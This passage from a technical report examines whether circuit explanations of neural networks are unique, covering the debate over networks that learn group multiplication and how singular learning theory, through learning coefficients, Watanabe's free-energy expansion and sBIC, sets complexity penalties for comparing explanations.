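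Other entries do conflict, and a further test would separate them. The appendix also lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in this network, and the first two differ only in the last gate, which takes input from two units, P and Q. The gate computes "not P" in the first interpretation and "Q and not P" in the second. These agree on all ordinary inputs, which never turn both units off, but an interchange intervention can turn both off. On (1,1), P is on and Q is off. Overwriting P with its activation on (0,1), where it is off, should give an output of 1 under the first interpretation and 0 under the second.

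The circuit search checked gates only against ordinary inputs, so it counted both. The algorithm search did use interventions, but it tested each mapping only on the units where that mapping places a variable. The experiment therefore shows that the usual tests are far too weak to select one explanation. It doesn't show how many of the 45,543 explanations would pass if all were tested on the same set of interventions.

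Méloux and colleagues doubt that sparsity alone can decide between explanations. In their experiments it could not single one out, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different candidate. The arithmetic above supports their doubt. In a regular model with 1,000 observations, the penalty for one extra parameter is about 3.5 nats, which two informative tests would outweigh. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every part of the network and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

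They also consider the pragmatic reply that nobody needs a unique explanation. If an engineer can use an explanation to predict what the network will do and to work out how to change it, a second explanation that serves equally well is not a problem. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. This reply is good when two explanations agree on every intervention anyone might want to make, but weaker when they have only agreed so far. An engineer who plans to edit the unit P needs to know which of the two gates is right, and can find out with one run of the network.

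### Alternative circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers began by testing circuits one at a time. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) applied pass-or-fail tests to six published circuits. Circuits hard-coded into a model did well, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

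Chen and colleagues (2026), cited in Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), found structurally different circuits for the same language-model task. All were sparse and faithful to the model. In one of them, no single connection was indispensable, so a test that removes connections one at a time could class every connection as redundant.

Yavuz's own experiments started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after a group of 18 units was removed. Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary, and used groups of 12 units in smaller models to make it possible to test all 4,096 subsets.

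The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and overwrote them with their activations from the first step alone (who is the main character?). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Twelve random units never did. The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight units. Often two subsets with no unit in common each changed it:

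| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Of these, with two separate subsets that each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

A single mechanism spread over many units fits the last column and is a simpler explanation than two mechanisms in one model. The effects of the units roughly added up, and the answer changed once their sum crossed a threshold. If the model's preference for "Scar" is weak, either half of a group may be enough to change the answer. Consistent with this, Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the preference was weak and in 4 of 13 where it was strong, though the line between weak and strong was chosen after seeing some of the data. Measuring how far each subset shifts the preference, instead of whether the answer changes, is a better way to test between the two explanations.

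A different experiment by Yavuz shows how much the replacement value matters. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected units to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had no effect. The drop also appeared on rephrased questions and new ones. These results fit two explanations equally well. The units may carry information about the capital in question, or they may supply a constant signal that the model needs for any answer.

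Resampling, which replaces the units' activations with those from another question, can distinguish the two ideas, while further zeroing experiments cannot. Resampling should do damage if the units carry information about the capital, but none if their signal is constant. Yavuz found almost no effect. The units' activations barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53.

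### A dispute about group multiplication

The disagreement over networks that combine reshufflings of five objects shows how hard it can be to find a decisive test, even with every weight and all 14,400 inputs available. In these simple networks, each of the two inputs has its own table of weights. The hidden units add the two contributions and set negative sums to zero (ReLU), and a third table turns the result into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

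The matrix account in *A Toy Model of Universality* uses representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every reshuffling, so that multiplying the matrices of two reshufflings gives the matrix of the combined reshuffling. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't break up into smaller ones. According to this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when that product is the identity matrix, as it is when $c = ab$.

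The evidence looked strong. Two irreducible representations, one with 4×4 matrices and one with 1×1 matrices, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The input tables had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which matches the number of entries in the two kinds of matrix (16 + 1).

In the coset account, a typical unit tests one fact about the answer, such as whether the combined reshuffling sends object 1 to place 5. Each of the two inputs contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of five cosets it belongs to. The contributions cancel if and only if the fact is true, so a unit that fires rules it out. There are 25 such facts, enough to identify any reshuffling of five objects.

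Stander and colleagues supported this with observations that the matrix account doesn't predict. In 228 networks, including some that combined reshufflings of six objects, more than 99% of the units took values that clustered by coset. The average correlation between output weights was 81.4% for units tied to the same coset, but −0.2% for units tied to different cosets of the same type, which often share an irreducible representation. If the representation organized the network, one would expect those units to resemble each other too.

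They also ran interventions, and every result matched the coset account's predictions. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so a network can't be using cosets. The table compares average accuracy.

| Intervention | Reshuffling networks | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
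| Swap the two input tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues also found that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the network's loss, which they thought the matrix account could not explain. The same change reduced the loss of the addition networks. Wu and colleagues explain this without cosets. ReLU($x$) equals half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and the $x$ parts cancel across units. Using $|x|$ therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers correctly. The coset account had passed these tests, but a network that worked differently would have given the same results.

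### What the two accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices in these networks shuffle a small set of vectors. For the 4×4 representation, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and every reshuffling of the five objects just permutes them. Each hidden unit belongs to a pair of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$. The group of units that uses this set then gives answer $z$ to inputs $x$ and $y$ the score

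$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left[a^{\top}(b - b')\right]$$

where $a$ is a fixed direction that all these units share. The inputs appear only in the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity when $z$ is the right answer. The network therefore treats every pair of inputs alike, apart from relabelling.

Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights have this vector structure exactly when they fit both a single irreducible representation and a set of cosets, which explains why both teams had good evidence. Each team described the individual units correctly but left out part of how they combine. The matrix account left the ReLU step unexplained. The coset account didn't determine which values the units should take, and it omitted a large bias term.

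The vector account also predicted that networks would learn one of two irreducible representations of this group more easily than the other. Both have 4×4 matrices, so on the matrix account they should be about equally easy to learn, yet networks learn one far more often. The smallest set of vectors for the common one has five members and requires 25 units, while the smallest set for the other has ten and requires 100. *A Toy Model of Universality* had already found the order in which networks favour the representations, and across all of them that order matches the order of set sizes.

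### Proof length against tightness

To compare the accounts more formally, Wu and colleagues turned explanations into proofs about accuracy. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a percentage that the network's accuracy is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. The verifier works in four steps:

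1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the idealized network's score for the right answer beats the best wrong answer.
3. It bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead in step 2 exceeds the distance in step 3. On those inputs the real network must be right.

A record of the program's run can serve as a machine-checkable formal proof, and a faster run gives a shorter proof. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but takes time proportional to the cube of the number of reshufflings. A good explanation should allow a faster check. Under the vector account, the idealized network treats all inputs alike, so step 2 needs only one run, and the total time grows with the square of the number of reshufflings.

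Over 100 networks, checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the verifier based on the vector account took 0.75 seconds. This verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half, so the mean guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. The verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, because the distance in step 3 always exceeded the lead in step 2.

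Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that many departed from the vector account, for instance because the direction $a$ varied between units. In the 55 networks where they found no departure, the mean guarantee was 91.7%. The vector account thus explains roughly half of these networks. It explains a smaller share of those trained on another group, the even permutations of five objects, where 78% departed from it.

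Here, proof length measures complexity, and the gap between the guaranteed accuracy and the true accuracy measures misfit. An explanation is valuable if it gives a better combination of the two than its rivals do, and than checking every input or guaranteeing nothing would. By this standard, the vector account is better than the coset account because only the vector account yields useful guarantees.

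But this method differs from free energy in three ways. First, it measures a proof's length in seconds and its tightness in percentage points, so when one proof is shorter and another tighter, it doesn't determine which explanation is better. Second, a proof must cover the worst case, and its guarantee can be loose because the inequalities were crude. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation and a loose one as only weak evidence against it. Third, the running time excludes the work of finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran an unreliable clustering step several times per network and kept the version with the best guarantee, a choice that a marginal likelihood would penalize.

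### Later work on the same networks

The dispute has since shifted to how abstract an explanation should be. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied networks that add numbers modulo $n$. Earlier researchers had described two rival circuits for this task, both of which place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" circuit adds the angles of the two inputs, while the "pizza" circuit averages their positions.

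McCracken and colleagues argue that clock and pizza both carry out the same algorithm, based on "approximate cosets". For example, a unit's activation might rise and fall 11 times as the input runs through all the numbers. With 66 numbers, the unit takes the same value on every sixth number, and those numbers form a true coset. With 67 numbers, the only true cosets are trivial, but the unit still responds to a set of numbers spaced roughly six apart. The network combines several such units with different frequencies, and only the right answer belongs to every set. If McCracken and colleagues are right, clock and pizza are rival descriptions of the detailed computation but not of the algorithm.

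This also complicates the comparison with addition modulo 53, which Wu and colleagues chose as a case where cosets are impossible. If the network uses approximate cosets, it might respond to the interventions as it does because it resembles the reshuffling networks. The results would then be less surprising, but they still wouldn't support exact cosets.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, from almost any random starting point, training drives each hidden unit towards a single irreducible representation, with weights that take a rank-one matrix form and line up between the input and output tables. Wu and colleagues had observed both properties in trained networks. The proof covers networks that square their sums instead of applying ReLU and that train on every pair of inputs. It supports the part of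 the matrix account that concerns single units, but it doesn't imply that the weights cluster by coset, because a rank-one matrix can be built from any vectors, including ones that the group does not shuffle among a small set.

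## Measuring complexity when parameters are redundant

Evidence from a few well-chosen interventions can outweigh a complexity penalty of a dozen nats. But rival explanations often predict almost equally well, and then the choice between them depends on the size of the penalty. BIC's penalty is too large for many singular models. The correct penalty depends on how much of the parameter space fits the data well.

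### Why the Gaussian approximation fails

The derivation of BIC treats the log-likelihood near the best setting, $\hat\theta$, as a quadratic bowl and the prior there as constant, which leaves a Gaussian integral:

$$p(D \mid M) \approx p(D \mid \hat\theta)\,\varphi(\hat\theta)\int e^{-\frac{n}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} I\,(\theta-\hat\theta)}\,d\theta = p(D \mid \hat\theta)\,\varphi(\hat\theta)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det I}}$$

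BIC keeps only the likelihood and the factor $n^{-d/2}$, because the other factors don't grow with $n$.

If the Fisher information matrix $I$ is not invertible, its determinant is zero and the right-hand side is infinite. The quadratic is flat in some direction, so under the approximation, parameter settings arbitrarily far away in that direction fit equally well. The actual likelihood may fall off more slowly than a quadratic, for instance with the fourth power of the distance, or it may stay level across the whole region the prior supports. These two cases call for different penalties, but the quadratic approximation gives the same infinite result for both.

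### The volume of near-optimal settings

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for singular models. It uses the KL divergence $K(\theta)$ from the true distribution to the model at $\theta$, which is zero exactly where the two match. Over $n$ observations, the log-likelihood at $\theta$ is about $nK(\theta)$ nats lower than that of the true distribution, so parameter settings with $K$ below about $1/n$ fit practically as well as the true distribution.

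Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings with $K(\theta) < \epsilon$. As Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, state the result, for small $\epsilon$ this volume is proportional to

$$\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The whole number $m$ is its multiplicity, and the logarithm disappears when $m = 1$. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the volume shrinks like $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* interprets $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting when we halve the tolerated error.

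Three example models each have two weights, $u$ and $v$, that lie between −1 and 1. The true output in each model is zero plus noise. Constant factors in $K$ don't matter.

- The model $ux_1 + vx_2$ gives each weight its own input, so $K = u^2 + v^2$. The near-optimal settings form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$.
- The model $(u+v)x$ depends only on the sum of the weights, so $K = (u+v)^2$. The near-optimal settings form a strip along the line $u = -v$, with area $4\sqrt\epsilon - \epsilon$.
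- The model $uvx$ puts the weights in series, so $K = u^2v^2$. Either weight can take any value if the other is zero. The near-optimal settings form a cross along the two axes, with area $4\sqrt\epsilon + 2\sqrt\epsilon\,\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The table gives the share of the square that lies within each tolerance.

| $K$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | $\epsilon = 0.000001$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
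|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% | 1 | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 1/2 | 1 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |

The redundancy in $(u+v)^2$ is the same everywhere, so one can replace the two weights with their sum and apply BIC to a regular model with one parameter. No such replacement works for $u^2v^2$, because the redundancy is different at the point where the lines $u=0$ and $v=0$ cross.

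With other models, $\lambda$ depends on the true function. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, gives the example of a network that outputs $b\,a^r x^r$, where $r$ is at least 2. Its $\lambda$ is $1/(2r)$ if the true function is zero, and 1/2 if it is any other function that the network can produce with weights inside the allowed range.

### Watanabe's expansion of the free energy

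With $\epsilon = 1/n$, the volume formula gives the complexity penalty in the free energy, which matches the excess message length for singular models. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives the full expansion. With the bounded terms collected into a remainder $R_n$, it is

$$F_n = nL_n(\theta_0) + R_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

The misfit is $nL_n(\theta_0)$, where $L_n(\theta_0)$ is the average negative log-likelihood per observation at a setting $\theta_0$ that reproduces the true distribution. The main penalty is $\lambda\log n$, which equals BIC's penalty in a regular model. The last term lowers the total to account for the multiplicity $m$. It grows very slowly with $n$, from 1.9 nats at a thousand observations to 2.6 at a million when $m = 2$.

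The remainder $R_n$ varies randomly from sample to sample but stays bounded as $n$ grows. Drton and Plummer describe it as generally very difficult to estimate in singular models. This matters for close comparisons, because a difference of 1/2 in $\lambda$ contributes 3.5 nats at a thousand observations, and a remainder of a few nats could cancel it.

The expansion also gives the expected excess loss on a new observation when the model averages its predictions over the posterior (the distribution of parameters given the data). This loss is about $\lambda/n$, the amount the next observation adds to the penalty.

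Two of the theory's assumptions need attention when it is applied to circuits. One is that some setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution exactly. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, an online exposition of the theory, describes a version for models with no such setting, in which $\theta_0$ is the best available one. This version also requires relatively finite variance, a condition that limits how much a setting's disadvantage can fluctuate from one observation to the next.

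The other assumption is that the observations are independent. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes extending the theory beyond that case as an open problem. Interchange interventions that reuse the same inputs in many pairs are not independent, so $n$ should not simply be the number of pairs.

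### The penalty depends on the unknown truth

The expansion explains the simulation in which Drton and Plummer fitted a mixture of two bell curves. They drew their two-component data from curves centred on −2 and 2, expecting 40% of the observations to come from the first. The prior was uniform for the share $\alpha$ and normal with standard deviation 4 for each mean. They computed every marginal likelihood by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from this prior.

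The slopes they measured, −2.98 and −1.62, are estimates of $-2\lambda$. In theory $\lambda$ is 3/2 for two-component data and 3/4 for data from a single bell curve, which gives slopes of −3 and −1.5. The second measured slope was a little steeper than predicted, but the theoretical line lay within their confidence bands.

The value 3/4 is the sum of the contributions from each parameter. Suppose the true distribution is a single bell curve centred on zero. When both fitted means are zero, $\alpha$ has no effect, so it contributes 0. Shifting the overall mean by $s$ adds a term proportional to $s^2$ to $K$, which contributes 1/2. Moving the two means apart by $t$ while keeping the overall mean at zero only widens the curve. The variance changes by an amount proportional to $t^2$, which adds a term proportional to $t^4$ to $K$ and contributes 1/4.

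Reduced-rank regression has more cases. It predicts several responses from several predictors through a matrix of limited rank, written as a product of two thinner matrices (like the query and key matrices of an attention head). For five responses and three predictors, Drton and Plummer list these learning coefficients:

| Rank allowed by the model | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 |
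|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | | |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The multiplicity is 1 everywhere except for the rank-3 model with true rank 0, where it is 2.

In the row for the model that allows rank 2, the coefficient is 6 if the true matrix has rank 2. This is half the model's 12 effective dimensions, so BIC is right. The coefficient is 4.5 if the true rank is 1, and 3 if the predictors have no effect. The rank-1 model behaves similarly. It multiplies a column of five numbers by a row of three, and when the true matrix is zero, its coefficient is 3/2 because only the three numbers in the row need to be nearly zero.

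Suppose the true rank is 1 and an analyst compares the rank-1 and rank-2 models on 1,000 observations. The BIC penalty is 2.5 log 1000, or 17.3 nats, higher for the larger model, while the penalty implied by the marginal likelihood is only log 1000, or 6.9 nats, higher. This helps explain why BIC tended to choose too small a rank in simulation studies that Drton and Plummer cite.

To look up the penalty for the rank-2 model in the table, the analyst needs to know the true rank already, which the analysis is supposed to find.

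Estimating the rank first and then looking up the penalty doesn't help. The best-fitting rank-2 matrix has rank 2 almost regardless of the truth, because noise makes a second direction look slightly useful. The analyst would then always read off 6, which is BIC's value. The learning coefficient jumps as the truth moves from rank 1 to rank 2, so an estimate very close to the true matrix can still have the wrong coefficient. (sBIC deals with this by averaging over the possible truths.)

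The jump also causes trouble when an effect is weak. Suppose the true function in the model $uvx$ is $0.01x$, so that $K$ is proportional to $(uv - 0.01)^2$. The near-optimal settings still form a thick cross until the tolerance $1/n$ is well below $0.01^2$, which requires $n$ well above 10,000. Until then, the free energy behaves as if the true effect were zero, even though the theoretical multiplicity is 1, not 2. The same can happen with a circuit component that has a small effect.

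### How mathematicians derive the coefficients

Learning coefficients are easy to read off when $K$ is a single product of powers. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of coordinates can always bring a function like $K$ into this form near any point. In the new coordinates,

$$K = u_1^{k_1}u_2^{k_2}\cdots u_d^{k_d}$$

apart from a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also stretches volumes by a factor proportional to $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of $(h_i+1)/k_i$ over all coordinates and all the patches needed to cover the zeros of $K$. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that tie for this minimum.

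The function $u^2v^2$ is already a product. Both coordinates give 1/2, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. For $u^2+v^2$, substituting $v = uw$ gives $u^2(1+w^2)$ and stretches areas by a factor of $u$, so $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$. Mathematicians call this substitution a blow-up, and complicated models need many blow-ups in succession.

*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) made the task suitable for computer algebra by replacing $K$, which often contains logarithms and integrals, with polynomials that are all zero exactly when the model matches the true distribution.

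For two parameters, the coefficient $\lambda$ can also be found graphically, using the Newton polygon. Each term $u^a v^b$ of $K$ gives a point $(a, b)$, and the polygon is the convex hull of these points together with everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at $(\delta, \delta)$, then $\lambda = 1/\delta$. The terms of $u^2+v^2$ give the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the diagonal enters at (1, 1) and $\lambda = 1$. The single term $u^2v^2$ gives the point (2, 2), so the diagonal enters there and $\lambda = 1/2$.

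The method gives the wrong coefficient when applied directly to $(u+v)^2$. The expansion $u^2+2uv+v^2$ has the same polygon as $u^2+v^2$, so the method gives 1 instead of the correct 1/2. Taking $u+v$ as a coordinate first fixes this, but other polynomials may need many such changes. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved an upper bound on how many are needed. Their algorithm finds the exact coefficient at a chosen point for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients.

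They applied it to networks that use the same matrix, built from two parameters, in every layer and square the values between layers. When the true output was zero, the coefficient was 3/4 for one layer, 1/4 for two, 3/28 for three and 3/124 for five. Deeper networks were therefore simpler by this measure. These two-parameter networks are test cases for methods that estimate the coefficient in large trained networks, where no exact value is known.

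Graziani's results cover polynomial networks with more parameters. Let $d$ be the number of parameters left after subtracting the network's continuous symmetries, such as scaling up one layer while scaling down the next. A setting that gives the true function is "good" if a small step in any of the remaining $d$ directions changes the function to first order. Provided no unit is degenerate, $\lambda$ is exactly $d/2$ if every setting that gives the true function is good. If one of these settings lies inside the parameter region and only $r$ of its $d$ directions change the function to first order, $\lambda$ is at most $(d+r)/4$. Several unrelated settings that compute the same function are therefore not enough to justify a lower penalty.

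### Factor models

Statisticians had used factor analysis for decades without knowing its learning coefficients. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, derived them. For $p$ measured quantities, a model with $k$ factors and a truth with $r$ factors,

$$\lambda = \frac{p(k+2) + r(p-k+1)}{4}, \qquad m = 1$$

Suppose 500 students each sit twelve tests, and two factors account for the correlations between their scores. The learning coefficient is 17.5 for the two-factor model and 20 for the three-factor model, but BIC would use 22.5 for the three-factor model. Each model's penalty is its coefficient times ln 500, so BIC penalizes the third factor by 31.1 nats when the correct penalty is 15.5.

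The derivation starts with the simplest case, one factor in the model and none in the truth. The parameters are $p$ noise variances and $p$ loadings, which measure how strongly the factor affects each test. Each noise variance contributes the usual 1/2. The loadings affect the correlations only through their pairwise products, and a calculation with a Newton polyhedron (the same construction in more dimensions) gives a contribution of 1/4 for each loading. The total is $3p/4$. Drton and colleagues then used blow-ups to reduce the case of $k$ factors to that of $k-1$.

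The formula holds for almost every covariance matrix with $r$ factors, but Drton and colleagues found exceptions in the one-factor model where the coefficient is even smaller.

### Three-layer networks

Networks with one hidden layer (three layers, counting input and output) are closer to the models in this report, and their coefficients can be far below half the parameter count. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, considers networks whose hidden units apply the S-shaped function tanh, trained on data whose true output is zero. With one input, one output and $H$ hidden units, the exact coefficient is

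$$\lambda = \frac{H + q(q+1)}{2(2q+1)}$$

where $q$ is the square root of $H$ rounded down. A network with 100 hidden units has 200 weights, so BIC would use 100. The formula gives 5.

Watanabe gives an upper bound on the coefficient for larger networks. A network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units has two million weights and a coefficient of at most about 13,737. If the input weights (those into the hidden units) are fixed at random and only the other million are trained, the model is regular and its coefficient is 500,000. Training more weights makes the model simpler in this case because the input weights can all shrink towards zero together, which leaves the hidden units little ability to fit noise. The bound is less useful for networks with many inputs and a single output, where it is no lower than the coefficient with fixed input weights.

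Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, allows the truth to contain some hidden units and covers many other smooth activation functions. Kurumadani describes the bound as a shopping problem. For one input, one output and tanh, it works like this:

1. The surplus hidden units can add the patterns $x$, $x^3$, $x^5$ and so on to the output, because the series for tanh has only odd powers. Each pattern is an item, and its price is its power.
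2. The budget is the number of surplus input weights. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of the last one.
3. The number of items bought, which cannot exceed the number of surplus output weights, is the surplus units' contribution to the bound on $2\lambda$. Each weight of a true unit adds 1 more.

With 100 surplus units and a true output of zero, the first ten items require 1, 3, 5, ..., 19, which add up to exactly 100. All ten therefore fit within the limit, so $\lambda$ is at most 5, which is its exact value.

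When the true network has a hidden unit, a surplus unit can also act as a near copy of it. Suppose there is one of each. Near the settings where the two are copies, the smallest item has size 2, so a limit of 1 allows half an item and the surplus unit adds only 1/4 to $\lambda$. The total is 5/4, which matches the known value for tanh networks with one input. At a thousand observations, the correct penalty for the surplus unit is 1.7 nats, while the BIC penalty for its two weights is 6.9.

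Kurumadani's bound is not always tight. For a linear network with $d$ inputs, $d$ hidden units, $d$ outputs and a true output of zero, the bound is $d^2/2$, but the exact coefficient is about $3d^2/8$. The bound's conditions suit continuous inputs, but if an input is binary, as in XOR, then $x$ and $x^3$ are equal and the analysis has to be redone.

### What the prior changes

In the factor model, any smooth prior that is positive everywhere gives the same coefficients. Such a prior multiplies the volume near the true settings by a positive, finite factor, so it changes only the bounded term of the free energy. Other priors can change the coefficients.

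For a single gain $g$ with $K = g^2$, an ordinary prior gives $\lambda = 1/2$. An analyst who is confident that the effect exists might instead choose a prior density proportional to $g^2$ near zero. This puts very little prior probability near zero and raises $\lambda$ to 3/2. Drton and Plummer note that $\lambda$ can exceed half the parameter count when the prior is zero at the singular settings.

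A prior can also lower the coefficient. In the mixture of two bell curves, suppose the prior density of the share $\alpha$ is proportional to $\alpha^{\phi-1}(1-\alpha)^{\phi-1}$, a simple Dirichlet distribution. $\phi = 1$ gives the uniform prior, and smaller values put more weight on a nearly empty component. When the truth is a single bell curve, the coefficient is 3/4 if $\phi$ is at least 1/2 and $(1+\phi)/2$ if it is smaller, so $\phi = 0.1$ gives 0.55. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (Watanabe and Watanabe, 2022) derives the coefficient and multiplicity under a Dirichlet prior for a mixture of two multinomial distributions, which describe counts in several categories.

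For circuit explanations, how the analyst parameterizes the model can matter even more. Suppose again that the larger of two nested explanations adds a second variable, with its own gain and its own direction in a 768-dimensional activation space, and that this variable has no effect. If the analyst gives the gain and the direction separate priors, each smooth and positive, then a gain near zero is enough for a good fit whatever the direction, and the second variable adds 1/2 to the coefficient.

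Alternatively, the analyst can multiply the gain and the direction into one vector of 768 numbers and put a smooth prior on that vector. If the variable has no effect, all 768 numbers have to be near zero, and the contribution is 384. At 10,000 observations, the leading penalty is then 4.6 nats under the first prior and 3,537 nats under the second, although both priors cover the same set of possible effects. If the variable has an effect and the outputs respond to all 768 numbers, the contribution is 384 under either prior.

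## Scoring models whose learning coefficients are known

The right learning coefficient depends on which smaller model the data came from, so Drton and Plummer designed sBIC to score a model under each possibility and average the results. The calculation needs only each model's best fit and a table of learning coefficients.

### One approximation for each possible truth

Write $M_i$ for a model and $j \le i$ when $M_j$ is either $M_i$ itself or a special case of it. Suppose the data came from $M_j$ and not from anything smaller. Watanabe's expansion, without its bounded terms, then approximates the marginal likelihood of $M_i$ by

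$$L'_{ij} = p(D \mid \hat\theta_i)\,\frac{(\log n)^{m_{ij}-1}}{n^{\lambda_{ij}}}$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ are the learning coefficient and multiplicity of $M_i$ when the truth lies in $M_j$. The likelihood is the same for every $j$, and only the penalty changes. This assumes that almost every distribution in $M_j$ gives $M_i$ the same coefficient, which Drton and Plummer say is true of every singular selection problem they know.

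The next step is to average over $j$, and the weights need care. The natural choice is the posterior distribution within $M_i$, but like estimating the rank first, it puts all the weight on the heaviest penalty and leads back to BIC. Drton and Plummer instead weight each $L'_{ij}$ by the posterior probability of $M_j$ among $M_i$ and its submodels. If every model is equally plausible beforehand, this gives

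$$L'_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} L'_{ij}\,L_j}{\sum_{j \le i} L_j}$$

where $L_j$ is the exact marginal likelihood of $M_j$.

This is circular because the exact marginal likelihoods are what the analyst wanted to find. Drton and Plummer therefore replace each $L_j$ on the right with its approximation $L'_j$, a step they present as a heuristic. This substitution gives one equation per model, with $L'_i$ on both sides.

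### Solving from the smallest model upward

The smallest model has no submodels, so its equation reduces to $L'_i = L'_{ii}$. When the smallest model is regular, as it usually is, the logarithm of this is its ordinary BIC. For any other model, multiplying out the fraction gives a quadratic equation:

$$(L'_i)^2 + b_i L'_i - c_i = 0, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j<i} L'_j - L'_{ii}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j<i} L'_{ij}\,L'_j$$

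Both $b_i$ and $c_i$ involve only smaller models, which the analyst has already solved. The two roots multiply to $-c_i$, which is negative, so exactly one of them is positive. A marginal likelihood has to be positive, which leaves

$$L'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-b_i + \sqrt{b_i^2 + 4c_i}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sBIC}_i = \log L'_i$$

As with BIC in this form, higher is better.

The sBIC penalty can't exceed BIC's. With a smooth, positive prior, $\lambda_{ij}$ is at most half the model's dimension and $m_{ij}$ is at least 1. With three or more observations, each $L'_{ij}$ is therefore at least as large as the value BIC would give, and so is any weighted average of them. In a regular model, every $\lambda_{ij}$ equals half the dimension and every $m_{ij}$ is 1, so the averaged values are identical and sBIC equals BIC whatever the weights.

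### One bell curve or two

Suppose 100 observations come from either a single bell curve with unknown mean or a mixture of two, all of known width. The mixture's best log-likelihood is 3 nats higher. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for the single curve. For the mixture, it is 3/4 if the data come from a single curve and 3/2 if they come from two. All multiplicities are 1. Only the difference in log-likelihood matters, so we can set the single curve's best likelihood to 1 and the mixture's to $e^3 \approx 20.086$.

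1. The single curve scores $L'_1 = L'_{11} = 100^{-1/2} = 0.1$.
2. If there is really one component, the mixture scores $L'_{21} = 20.086 \times 100^{-3/4} = 0.6352$.
3. If there are really two, it scores $L'_{22} = 20.086 \times 100^{-3/2} = 0.0201$.
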